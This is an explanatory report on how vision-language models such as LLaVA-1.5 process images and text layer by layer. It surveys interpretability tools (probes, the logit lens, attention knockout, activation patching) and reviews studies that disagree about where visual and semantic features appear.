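# Where vision-language models process images and text: locating visual and semantic features by layer

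## How a vision-language model is built and how a computation is located in it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, given a photograph of a brown cow and the question "What colour is the cow?", it produces the word "brown". Most VLMs contain a large language model, the kind of network behind text chatbots. The VLM converts the photograph into a series of vectors (long lists of numbers) and combines them with the vectors for the words of the question in a single sequence. The language model passes this sequence through a few dozen layers and predicts the answer from the final vector.

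Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a trained network carries out. In vision-language models, they have asked which layers hold visual features such as colour and shape, which hold a meaning that a picture of a cow shares with the word "cow", and at which layers information about colour reaches the position where the model predicts its next word. Their answers differ, sometimes for the same model. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models and tasks, but a good part comes from the methods, because "where" can mean several things and each tool measures only one or two of them. Nearly all the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because the tools need access to vectors inside the network.

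### From photograph to answer

LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is the easiest model to understand. It is well behind current systems, but it is open and simple, and researchers still run new experiments on it. For example, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tests it alongside the newer Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. LLaVA-1.5 is an adapter model, which means its developers joined an existing vision encoder and an existing language model with a small network called the connector.

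The model scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 square patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels. Handling patches much as a language model handles words goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The paper showed that a plain transformer, the architecture of language models, classifies images very well when given the picture as a sequence of patches and trained on enough data.

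The 576 patches go into the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5 this is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). *OnceSelect* (2026) follows the usual practice of taking the vectors from the second-to-last layer. Each patch is then a vector of 1,024 numbers. Because the encoder's layers mix the patches with one another, the vector for a bit of brown flank already contains some information about the animal around it. The picture has therefore gone through more than twenty layers of visual processing before it reaches layer 1 of the language model, which matters when interpreting a finding that the language model's early layers do little to the image.

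The connector converts each image vector of 1,024 numbers to the length the language model uses, which is 4,096 numbers per position in the version with 7 billion parameters. In the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, replaced it with a small two-layer network and got better results. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for the larger version, with 13 billion parameters, where the connector takes in 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and outputs 576 vectors of 5,120. These output vectors are the image tokens. A token is one position in the sequence that the language model processes. For text, it is a word or a piece of a word. An image token has the same length as a word's vector, but it need not match any word in the vocabulary.

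Next, the model splits the question "What colour is the cow?" into a few query tokens and looks up a vector for each in a table. It joins the image tokens and the query tokens into one sequence, with the image first. The model predicts the answer from the position of the last token in the sequence. This token is usually a piece of formatting that marks the start of the assistant's reply. It has almost no content of its own, so the information it contributes to the answer has to come from other tokens.

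A language model of this type has a causal mask, which lets each position take in information only from earlier positions. Because the image tokens come before the query tokens, information can pass from the image tokens to the query tokens but not back, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The image tokens therefore go through the same computation whether the question is about the cow, the fence or the weather. The model must pick out the cow's colour in response to the question, rather than the green of the grass, at the query tokens or at the last token.

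After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an output matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model answers with the most probable word, here "brown".

The language model inside LLaVA-1.5 was trained only on text before it received image tokens. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) describe the later training in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. The developers first trained the connector alone on 558,000 pairs of images and texts, then trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and replies. They left the vision encoder unchanged throughout. Largely because of this history, it is an open question whether the image tokens in these models come to resemble text, and at what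 depth.

Some VLMs bring image features from the encoder into the language model through extra cross-attention layers, rather than placing the image in the token sequence. Llama-3.2-Vision has one such layer after every fourth ordinary attention block. Other VLMs, such as Chameleon, are native multimodal models, trained from scratch on images and text to generate both.

### Layers, heads and neurons

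Each position in the sequence has one vector that runs from the bottom of the stack to the top. Interpretability researchers call it the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that, in the notation of Zhang and colleagues put into words and with the normalisation steps left out,

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

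Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Each layer has multiple attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. (This "query" is unrelated to the query tokens.) The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. In the cow example, a head at the last token might place most of its weight on the word "cow", or on the patches that show the animal's flank, and so bring information from those vectors to the last token.

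The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry that the non-linear function produces is the value of one neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to its value.

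Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the final vector is the sum of what all the components added, and a word's logit is nearly a linear function of that vector. This lets a researcher calculate how much each head or neuron raised the logit of "brown" relative to that of "black". A drawback of the additive design is that whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there until a later component cancels it, even if no later component uses it.

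The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers and the 13-billion-parameter version has 40, so layer 16 is halfway through the first but not the second. To compare them, researchers use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 20 of 40 both have a relative depth of 0.5. This convention lets researchers plot both networks on one axis, but two networks may do different work at the same relative depth.

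### Tools that read the vectors

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diagnostic tools, which inspect the network's vectors without changing them, from causal tools, which alter a vector and observe the effect on the output. Diagnostic tools require less computation and were applied to VLMs early.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property from the vectors at a given layer and position. For the cow, a researcher would collect a few thousand photographs of cows labelled by coat colour, run each through the VLM, save the vector at the word "cow" after layer 14, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the colour from the vector. The researcher would then test the probe on photographs not used in training. Good accuracy means that the colour is present at that layer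 in a form that a linear classifier can detect. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer. The main drawback, according to Lin and colleagues, is that each property needs its own labelled data and its own trained classifier.

The logit lens needs no training. Normally the output matrix applies only to the last token's vector after the final layer. The lens applies it early:

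word probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(output matrix × vector after layer ℓ)

If "brown" ranks first at layer 20, the vector at that layer is already close to the one that would make the model answer "brown". A researcher can apply the lens at any position, including image tokens, and list the words closest to the vector for a patch of flank or sky.

The logit lens can miss information in the middle layers because it assumes that their vectors are already in the format the output matrix uses. When they are not, the lens returns noise. Palacios and colleagues applied both the lens and a logistic regression to the last token of multiple-choice questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logistic regression reached about the accuracy of the complete model at around layer 14 of 32, while the accuracy of the lens rose only later. They interpret this to mean that the answers are already separable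 by the middle of the network, and that the later layers convert them into the output vocabulary, in this case the letter of the right option. A study that used only the lens would have placed the answer in too late a layer.

### Tools that change the computation

Attention knockout blocks attention from one group of tokens to another at chosen layers. The causal mask already adds a number to each attention score before the softmax, either zero where one position may attend to another or minus infinity where it may not. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a forbidden position gets no weight. A knockout adds minus infinity to more of the scores, for instance wherever the last token would attend to an image token.

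The softmax then spreads the lost weight over the remaining tokens. In an example with invented numbers, a head at the last token gives weight 0.2 to the image tokens, 0.5 to the query tokens and 0.3 to everything else. Blocking the image tokens raises the weight on the query tokens to 0.625 and the weight on the rest to 0.375. When a knockout does damage, these increases may therefore contribute to it, along with the loss of the image.

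Zhang and colleagues apply the knockout to a window of nine neighbouring layers, slide the window up the stack, and record the relative change in the probability of the answer:

relative change = (probability after − probability before) / probability before × 100

If "brown" falls from 0.80 to 0.60, again with invented numbers, the change is −25%. A dip at layer 20 on such a graph comes from blocking roughly layers 16 to 24. Other window sizes gave similar trends. Salazar and colleagues use a harsher test, blocking a connection at all layers at once. When only a window is blocked, information can still cross at layers below or above it, so a small effect may only mean that the information crosses at several depths.

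Layer skipping removes more than a knockout does, because the image tokens also miss all the processing in the skipped layers. Palacios and colleagues copy the image tokens' vectors unchanged from one layer to a higher one and block the text tokens from attending to them in between. They skip either a window of five layers or progressively more layers, starting from the bottom. They scale the results so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with no image. If skipping a stretch of layers harms performance but a knockout over the same stretch does not, those layers were processing the image tokens in a way that no text token had yet used.

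Activation patching is the most informative tool and needs the most care. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard form, which uses three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a normal input and saves the resulting vectors. The corrupted run uses a changed input that produces a different output. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one or more vectors with their saved clean versions. If the clean answer returns, the replaced vectors carried information the answer depended on. The researcher repeats this for every layer and every group of tokens. A causal locus is a layer and token position where an intervention markedly changes the answer.

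There are two common ways to make the corrupted input. Noise patching corrupts the original input with random noise. In text models, researchers add random numbers to the vectors of the key words, and Zhang and Nanda follow the usual practice of using noise with three times the spread of those vectors. For a VLM, Salazar and colleagues replace the photograph with an image of uniform random noise. Counterfactual patching uses a second valid input with a different correct answer, such as the same question with a photograph of a black cow. Salazar and colleagues build such pairs by changing a drawn shape while keeping its colour and position, or by mirroring a photograph to swap left and right. They keep only the pairs for which the model answers correctly on both inputs.

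The choice between noise and replacement can change the result. Zhang and Nanda re-examined a well-known finding about GPT-2 XL, a text model from 2019, which had located the recall of facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower in the MLPs of its early and middle layers. With noise, they reproduced a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the landmark with another landmark, the peak did not stand out, and across their settings it was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use, and they have some evidence for this. One attention head that, on earlier evidence, helps with a task about names appeared to hurt it under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They do not call the results from noise illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement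 gave the sharper peak. Results also depend on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda report that slightly less noise than usual can leave the model still able to complete the sentence correctly, so there is little to restore. Overall, the case for valid pairs is stronger, and both papers recommend them.

### The restoration score

To compare patches one needs a number. Salazar and colleagues use the restoration score, the share of the probability gap between the two runs that a patch recovers. Take the brown cow as the original input and the black cow as the counterfactual, so that the counterfactual answer is "black". Then

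restoration score = (P(black) after patching − P(black) before patching) / (P(black) in its own run − P(black) before patching)

In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "black" a probability of 0.02 when shown the brown cow and 0.92 when shown the black cow. The researcher then runs the model on the brown cow again and, at layer 12, replaces the vectors of all image tokens with those from the black-cow run. This raises the probability of "black" to 0.65. The score is (0.65 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70, which means the patch recovered 70% of the gap. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

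Some values of the score are known in advance. Replacing all the image tokens before layer 1 must give a score of 1, because the question is the same in both inputs and the whole input therefore becomes the counterfactual one. Replacing the last token's vector after the final layer must also give 1, because the model computes its prediction from that vector only. Replacing vectors at the layers in between can show where the image tokens stop affecting the prediction, where the last token starts to affect it, and whether the query tokens carry the answer in the meantime. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a vector taken from layer N comes from a run in which all the layers below N processed the clean input, so a high score shows that the information has arrived there by layer N, but not which layer put it there.

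Probabilities also distort the results because they grow exponentially with the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. With the cow figures, if "black" and "brown" were the only possible answers, a patch that moved the difference between their logits halfway from one run to the other would score 0.34, and a patch that moved it a quarter of the way would score 0.08. A steady shift over several layers would then look sudden on the graph. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a specific wrong one. Zhang and Nanda also recommend it, because it gives finer control over what the experiment locates and can detect components that work against the right answer, which a measure based on probability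 can overlook. The logit difference can mislead too, since a patch that simply breaks the computation can bring two unequal logits closer together and look like a partial success.

A low score can also come from a change in the model's wording. When Salazar and colleagues asked a model where in the image a shape was, noise patching scored 0.08, even though the correct position ranked highest among the four permitted answers in every case. The model had started to answer "center", which was not one of the four, and gave that word most of the probability.

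### Four meanings of "where"

A claim that some layer is "where" a VLM handles the colour of the cow can mean any of the following.

| What "where" means | Tool | What one would observe with the cow |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information can be read | Probe, logit lens | A classifier tells brown cows from black ones by the vectors at this layer |
| Where the model uses it | Counterfactual patching | Vectors from the black-cow photograph turn the answer from "brown" to "black" |
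| Where it is necessary | Attention knockout, layer skipping | With this connection or these layers out of action, the model no longer answers "brown" |
| Where it is sufficient | Noise patching | The photograph is random noise, and the saved vectors from this place alone bring back "brown" |

This report follows Salazar and colleagues in matching use, necessity and sufficiency to three separate interventions. They argue that a researcher has to combine the three interventions before saying which route a model takes.

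Even an accurate probe cannot replace any of the three. Training a classifier will find whatever pattern in the 4,096 numbers predicts the label, but the VLM's later layers have fixed weights and respond only to certain patterns, which need not include the one the probe found. For example, a classifier could tell a brown cow from a black one using the raw pixels, but this would not show that the answer is computed there. A probe may also learn a feature that correlates with the property. If the black cows in the sample are mostly of one breed, the classifier may be detecting the shape of the head. And because the residual stream keeps what layers have written, a probe may find colour at the word "cow" in layer 25, long after the last component that uses it. Salazar and colleagues found a case of this kind, in which the query tokens contained enough information to name the object in the picture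 but the normal answer did not depend on them. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear classifier misses.

A model can use a connection without needing it if another connection can carry the same information. Suppose the colour can reach the last token either directly from the image tokens or through the query tokens, and either route is enough. Cutting either route alone changes nothing, so a researcher who uses only knockouts might conclude that neither matters, even though the model was relying on one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate, and it occurs in practice. In text models, other components partly take over when researchers disable one, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the replacements made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution. In VLMs, Salazar and colleagues cut a route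 that patching had shown to be in use, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

The test of sufficiency fails in the opposite case, where the answer needs two components together (an AND gate). Suppose one head locates the cow and another retrieves the colour at that location. Restoring only one head in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted, even though disabling either head would break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish between patching clean vectors into a corrupted run, which tests whether the vectors are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted vectors into a clean run, which tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Vectors can pass either test without passing the other.

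By that scheme, counterfactual patching is also a test of sufficiency, and the claim that it reveals what the model uses needs a further argument. In noise patching, random noise carries no information about the cow that conflicts with the saved vectors, so even a route that the model normally ignores can determine the answer. In counterfactual patching, the rest of the sequence still encodes the brown cow. If the patched query tokens encode "black", the untouched image tokens encode "brown", and the model answers "black", then the query tokens have determined the answer despite conflicting information. That is better evidence that the model normally relies on them than the same result under noise patching. It is still an inference, because no real photograph would produce a sequence in which one part encodes a brown cow and another part a black one.

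The components that patching finds also depend on how the two inputs differ. If two photographs differ only in the colour of a cow's coat, patching will find the vectors that carry that colour. It will not find the components that identify the question as one about colour, or those that locate the cow in the field, because these do the same thing in both runs and swapping their outputs changes nothing. To find them, the researcher has to use a pair in which the question or the cow's position differs.

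## What image tokens carry at each layer

### Stages inside the vision encoder

In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study what the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder do. They delete every encoder layer after a chosen one and pass the resulting image vectors through the connector into the language model. They then apply the logit lens to the image tokens at layer 25 of the language model, where they had found meaningful words to be most common. This gives a grid with one word per patch. For a bear standing by a river, the grid might contain "fur", "paw", "rock" and "water", each roughly in its place. They repeat the procedure, cutting the encoder at every other layer.

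When the cut comes in the first few layers, most patches decode to punctuation or blank space. Words for local attributes, such as "fur" and "yellow", become more common from layer 5 of the encoder, peak at around layer 15 of 24 and then drop suddenly, while the names of whole objects, such as "bear" and "rock", replace them. Li and colleagues counted these words in 50 photographs, using lists of attribute and object words they had drawn up for each object. As a second check, they answered questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" with "yes" whenever the object's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the grid. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until about layer 12, then rose. They conclude that the shallow to middle layers recognise attributes such as colour and texture, which many objects share, and that the middle to deep layers determine which object has them.

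The order is believable, but the layer numbers are less certain. The connector learned to translate the output of the encoder's last layers, and Li and colleagues accept that training a new connector for each cut would be a more rigorous test. They argue that the connector must have learned to handle the early layers' contributions too, because the residual stream carries them into the finished vectors. But during training the connector received these contributions only as part of the full sum. An early layer might already separate cows from horses in a form the connector cannot translate, and object names would then show up at a later layer than they should.

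An error in the other direction is also possible, because the unfinished vectors pass through 25 layers of the language model before decoding, and those layers may produce some of the object names.

### What enters the language model

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, measured how much each network contributes. They tested whether image tokens identify the parts of an animal or a person, such as a cat's ear or a horse's hoof. This is a demanding test because a patch of brown hair could belong to a cow's neck or its leg, and only the rest of the picture shows which. Their data consist of 2,840 labelled regions in 567 photographs. They apply the logit lens to every patch in a region and note how high the right word ranks among all the words in the vocabulary:

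identifiability = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

Each region gets the score of its best patch. In a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, rank 1 gives a score of 1, rank 8 gives 0.80 and rank 100 still gives 0.56. LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, a similar model built on a different language model, averaged about 0.8 or more.

Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the patches of a part and the rest of the image, in the encoder, in the language model, or in both. Blocking it in the language model alone lowered identifiability only slightly, and most parts already scored fairly high at layer 0, before any processing by the language model. Most of the context that makes an ear recognisable therefore comes from the encoder. When they blocked attention in both networks, scores fell sharply, except for a few parts, such as a person's leg, that are recognisable in isolation.

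When Takishita and colleagues blocked attention in the encoder alone, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 recovered most of the loss and ended up much closer to the intact model than to the one with attention blocked in both the encoder and the language model. The two 7-billion-parameter models recovered less. If the language model only used what the encoder supplied, blocking the encoder alone should have done nearly as much damage as blocking both. In the larger model, identifiability normally rises in two steps, at about 20% and 40% of the language model's depth, and these steps moved to later layers as the encoder supplied less context. Takishita and colleagues take this to mean that the language model uses extra layers to rebuild the missing context.

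When they blocked the last six layers of the encoder, the larger LLaVA lost almost nothing. Blocking the last 12 and then the last 18 layers lowered its scores towards those with all 24 blocked. They attribute the loss that the language model cannot repair to the encoder's first six layers. Their results fit layers 7 to 18 better, because the scores were almost the same whether they blocked the last 18 layers or all 24. That range includes layer 12, where the accuracy of Li and colleagues' grids begins to rise, and layer 15, where their attribute words peak.

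CLIP's image vectors carry a good deal of meaning that a language model can use directly, but CLIP's own matching of images to text recovers it poorly. Takishita and colleagues restricted CLIP's summary of the image to one region and compared it with CLIP's text vectors for the names of parts. This method identified parts far less well than LLaVA, which uses the same image encoder. They suspect the cause is CLIP's text encoder, which seems to capture parts less well than whole objects.

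### Which tokens hold the object

Since the encoder mixes the patches, the information that the picture contains a cow could be anywhere among the 576 image tokens. Earlier research on vision transformers found background patches with unusually long vectors, known as register tokens, that appeared to store information about the whole image. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLaVA-1.5 depends on these register tokens or on the tokens at the object's location.

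Neo and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a standard collection with outlined objects, and chose simple scenes with one small example of the target object. Models often infer an object from its surroundings, so they kept only photographs in which the model identified the object normally but failed once it was covered with noise. They then used the unaltered photographs and replaced selected image tokens at the language model's input with an average token computed from 50,000 other photographs. This removes the information specific to the picture from those tokens but keeps what is typical of images.

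In three separate tests, the model had to mention the object in a description, answer a yes-or-no question about its presence, and answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Replaced tokens (average number) | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
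| Tokens on the object and next to it (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens with the highest estimated influence on the answer (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Neo and colleagues report that identification falls by over 70% when they remove the object's tokens, but that figure includes removing the ring of neighbouring tokens. Removing only the tokens on the object causes a third of the descriptions to fail. The model could not identify the object in these photographs without the object's own pixels, so when it still names the object after those tokens are removed, information from the pixels must have spread to other tokens. The encoder's attention is the obvious cause, although an object outline that fits the patch grid badly could also contribute. The spread is mostly local, since also removing one ring of neighbours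 more than doubles the failure rate.

The first two tests probably used only about 40 photographs, although 4,318 passed the filters. The tests' unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens. But LLaVA-Phi, a related model, gave the same pattern with even larger drops, and a bigger experiment has since confirmed the main result.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked models to list the objects in 1,720 photographs. They tested 2,248 objects and painted out each one realistically to check that the models were not guessing from context. Replacing the tokens on the object, about 8% of the image tokens on average, lowered accuracy from 58% to 19% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and from 65% to 31% in the 13-billion-parameter version. In InternVL3.5-8B, a much newer model that also receives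 enlarged sections of the photograph, accuracy fell from 83% to 33%. Replacing the same share of tokens at random lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in each model, and replacing register tokens had almost no effect.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled all the image tokens before they entered the language model. Accuracy in naming objects hardly changed, and in the LLaVA models it rose slightly. When they asked for the coordinates of a box around the object instead, shuffling reduced the smaller LLaVA model's success rate from 35% to 2%. Image tokens therefore carry enough information about an object's identity for the model to name it regardless of their order, but the model relies largely on that order to locate the object.

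*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion from inside the vision encoder. It first studies CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". It applies noise patching to one token at one encoder layer at a time, measures the effect with the same kind of ratio as the restoration score, and checks whether the tokens with large effects lie in the marked box around the target. Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the box was 0.062, so a token's location barely predicted its effect. The correlation was just as weak in six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, ranging from −0.02 to 0.09 with two ways of corrupting the image. Individual tokens did have large effects, and several of the strongest in CLIP lay completely outside the box.

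Neo and colleagues test whether a group of tokens is necessary by removing it from an otherwise normal input, while Kumar S and colleagues test whether a single token is sufficient by restoring it in a noisy image. If recognising the lady takes a dozen patches together, restoring one of them may have little effect, even if it is in the middle of her shirt. Neo and colleagues also intervene later, when the language model receives the encoder's output, whereas Kumar S and colleagues intervene inside the encoder, where a token can still pass its content to other positions. CLIP's matching score comes from one summary position that draws on the whole image. LLaVA discards that position and keeps the patches.

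The overlap measure exaggerates the disagreement. Kumar S and colleagues divide the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover together, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. They present a token that restored 72% of the score with an overlap of 0.049 as an example of poor alignment, but that token could be completely inside its target. The tokens with zero overlap are better evidence of poor alignment. Kumar S and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the removal experiments are stronger evidence about which image tokens the language model needs.

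Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found little sign that register tokens carry anything specific to the image by the time they leave the encoder. When the researchers compared the average register tokens of 1,000 photographs, every cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Deleting the tokens left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score practically unchanged, at 52.8, compared with 52.7 before. These results weaken the idea that register tokens reconcile the findings by affecting the encoder's output from the background. The tokens may still matter at earlier encoder layers, which Fan and colleagues did not test in this way.

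### From image tokens to output words

Image tokens pass through every layer of the language model, although the model was not trained to predict a word at their positions. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to these tokens and found that, in late layers, many decode to words for what the patch shows. Some of the words are quite specific, such as "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross" for patches of a patterned sweater. Others are in Chinese or Korean.

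To measure how common this is, they took 170 photographs with fairly large objects and counted how many of the object's tokens had the object's name as their top word. At the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% did. That layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from another family, only 6.5% of the tokens matched at the best layer, which was on average 25.1 out of 29. In both models, the best match comes late, at relative depths of 0.78 and 0.87, but even there most of the object's tokens do not decode to its name.

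These numbers seem to conflict with Takishita and colleagues' finding that parts are readable at layer 0 because the two teams scored their logit lens results differently. Neo and colleagues count a token only when the right word ranks first, while Takishita and colleagues give substantial credit for rank 100 and score a whole region by its best patch. The right word can rank fairly high for an image token from the start and take another 25 layers to reach first place.

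Neo and colleagues also tested which layers use these tokens to produce the answer. Using 100 open questions and LLaVA-1.5, they stopped the last token from attending to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, over windows of about ten layers. This had no effect in layers 1 to 10, but it removed 10% of the correct answers in layers 11 to 20, 18% in layers 15 to 24 and 11% in layers 21 to 31. Blocking the rest of the image instead removed 12% in the first ten layers and very few afterwards, so the last token seems to take in general context early and information about the object later. Blocking attention to the bottom row of image tokens had no effect, which is evidence against an earlier proposal that the model collects a summary of the picture there.

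When the last token was blocked from attending to the object's tokens at every layer, the model still gave 67% of the answers, so much of the information must be able to reach it through other positions. Blocking does the most damage in a window that ends at layer 24, just before the image tokens are easiest to decode as words, so the model can evidently use an image token that does not yet look like an output word.

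The words that the logit lens finds at image tokens may even be a by-product that the model doesn't use. In a picture of several apples, Neo and colleagues found number words at background tokens, as if the model had stored a count there. But when they replaced those tokens, the description did not change, and the number words still appeared under the lens.

### When image tokens resemble language

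The logit lens is a poor guide to early layers, so *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the vectors from one layer of a language model. It learns thousands of fixed directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Because so few are active at once, a feature often stands for one recognisable topic, which researchers can identify from the texts that activate it.

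Venhoff and colleagues joined CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b, a small text model for which a full set of these dictionaries already existed. They trained only the connector, a single matrix, and left both networks unchanged so the dictionaries remained valid. At each of the 26 layers, they measured how accurately the text dictionary rebuilt the image tokens and how many features it needed. They also took the three most active features in each picture, after discarding very common ones, and had GPT-4o judge whether the description of any of them matched something in the picture. All three measures levelled off around layer 18, a relative depth of 0.69. They conclude that image tokens fit the language model's features only from the middle to late layers, and they question whether current adapter models join the two networks in the best way.

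The reconstruction error is the weakest of the three measures because it is a squared distance, which grows with the length of the vector. Neo and colleagues note that image tokens usually have much longer vectors than text tokens, so some of the early error may reflect length alone. Vector length is less likely to explain the match between descriptions and pictures, which also rises steeply in the middle to late layers. The model was also weaker than an ordinary VLM, scoring 40% on a standard question-answering test on which LLaVA-1.5 scores 62%.

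*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, by Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), disputes this view. They too distrust the logit lens in early layers, and they object that Venhoff and colleagues used indirect measures instead of following particular concepts. They take the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3 4B, then adjust the pixels of a plain grey image until its image tokens at that layer point in the same direction. They then ask GPT-5, which had no part in making the image, what it depicts. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the text vector contained information about what Jupiter looks like.

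The independent judge is essential because optimising pixels can easily produce patterns that score well on one network but that no other network recognises. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues build the image from layers of coarse and fine detail, and repeatedly shift it and add noise while they optimise. They also subtract two baselines, the average vector of 100 assorted words from the word's vector and the average token of a grey image from the image tokens.

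Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts at seven of Gemma's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons when the question named the category, such as "What season is in the image?". Guessing among four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without such hints, GPT-5 could reliably recognise only animals. It did not recognise famous people or nationalities at any layer. Some of the images contained the concept's name in writing, so part of the success may come from GPT-5 reading a word, but the researchers did not count how many. Reading would still show a link between a word written in an image and the same word as text, but this is different from a link between a picture of a bear and the word "bear".

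Recognition nearly vanished at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma and partly returned at layers 25 and 30. Tests with ordinary photographs gave a similar pattern. In the early and late layers, the word "apple" was closer to photographs of apples than of oranges, and "orange" was closer to photographs of oranges. Between about layers 15 and 22, both words were closer to white noise than to either fruit. InternVL3-8B had no such gap in either test, so the gap may be specific to Gemma 3. A failure of the optimisation method also proves little, because the optimisation may have missed an image that exists.

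*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares image tokens with text vectors from several layers, whereas Neo, Venhoff and Wybitul and their colleagues all fix the text layer in advance. It runs about three million short image captions through the language model and stores the vector of each word in context at eight layers. For a given image token, it then finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, from any of those layers. A patch showing part of a tower might match the word "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judges whether any of the five words relates to the patch and its surroundings, and it agreed substantially with human judges on 1,020 cases.

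Across 15 models and averaged over layers, this method made 68% of the image tokens interpretable. Comparing the same tokens with the word vectors at the language model's input gave 32%, and the logit lens gave 24%. Krojer and colleagues built nine of the models by combining three language models with three image encoders and training only the connector. One of the encoders, DINOv2, had learned from images without any text, but its tokens were still consistently interpretable. Among existing models, between 55% and 62% of the tokens were interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only about a third were in two larger models.

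The judging is equally lenient for all three methods. One related word in five is enough, and the relation may be abstract or concern another part of the picture. But the stored vectors come only from captions, which mostly name visible things, while the other two methods search a whole vocabulary that includes many word fragments and punctuation marks. This difference may explain some of the gap between 68% and 32%, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the judgements.

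One of the paper's examples shows what the logit lens gets wrong. At a patch containing the printed word "couch", the closest stored vectors were for "couch", but the logit lens gave "potato". The model had apparently continued the phrase, as it would with text, and the lens decoded the continuation.

When image tokens enter the language model, they mostly resemble text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. With the Qwen2 language model and the SigLIP encoder, the best matches came from layer 16 whatever layer the image token was at. A text vector at the input represents a word by itself, but by the middle layers it also reflects the meaning of its sentence. Krojer and colleagues infer that the connector learns to produce vectors that reflect context in this way. Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that the lengths of meaningful image tokens on entry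 match those of vectors in the middle layers.

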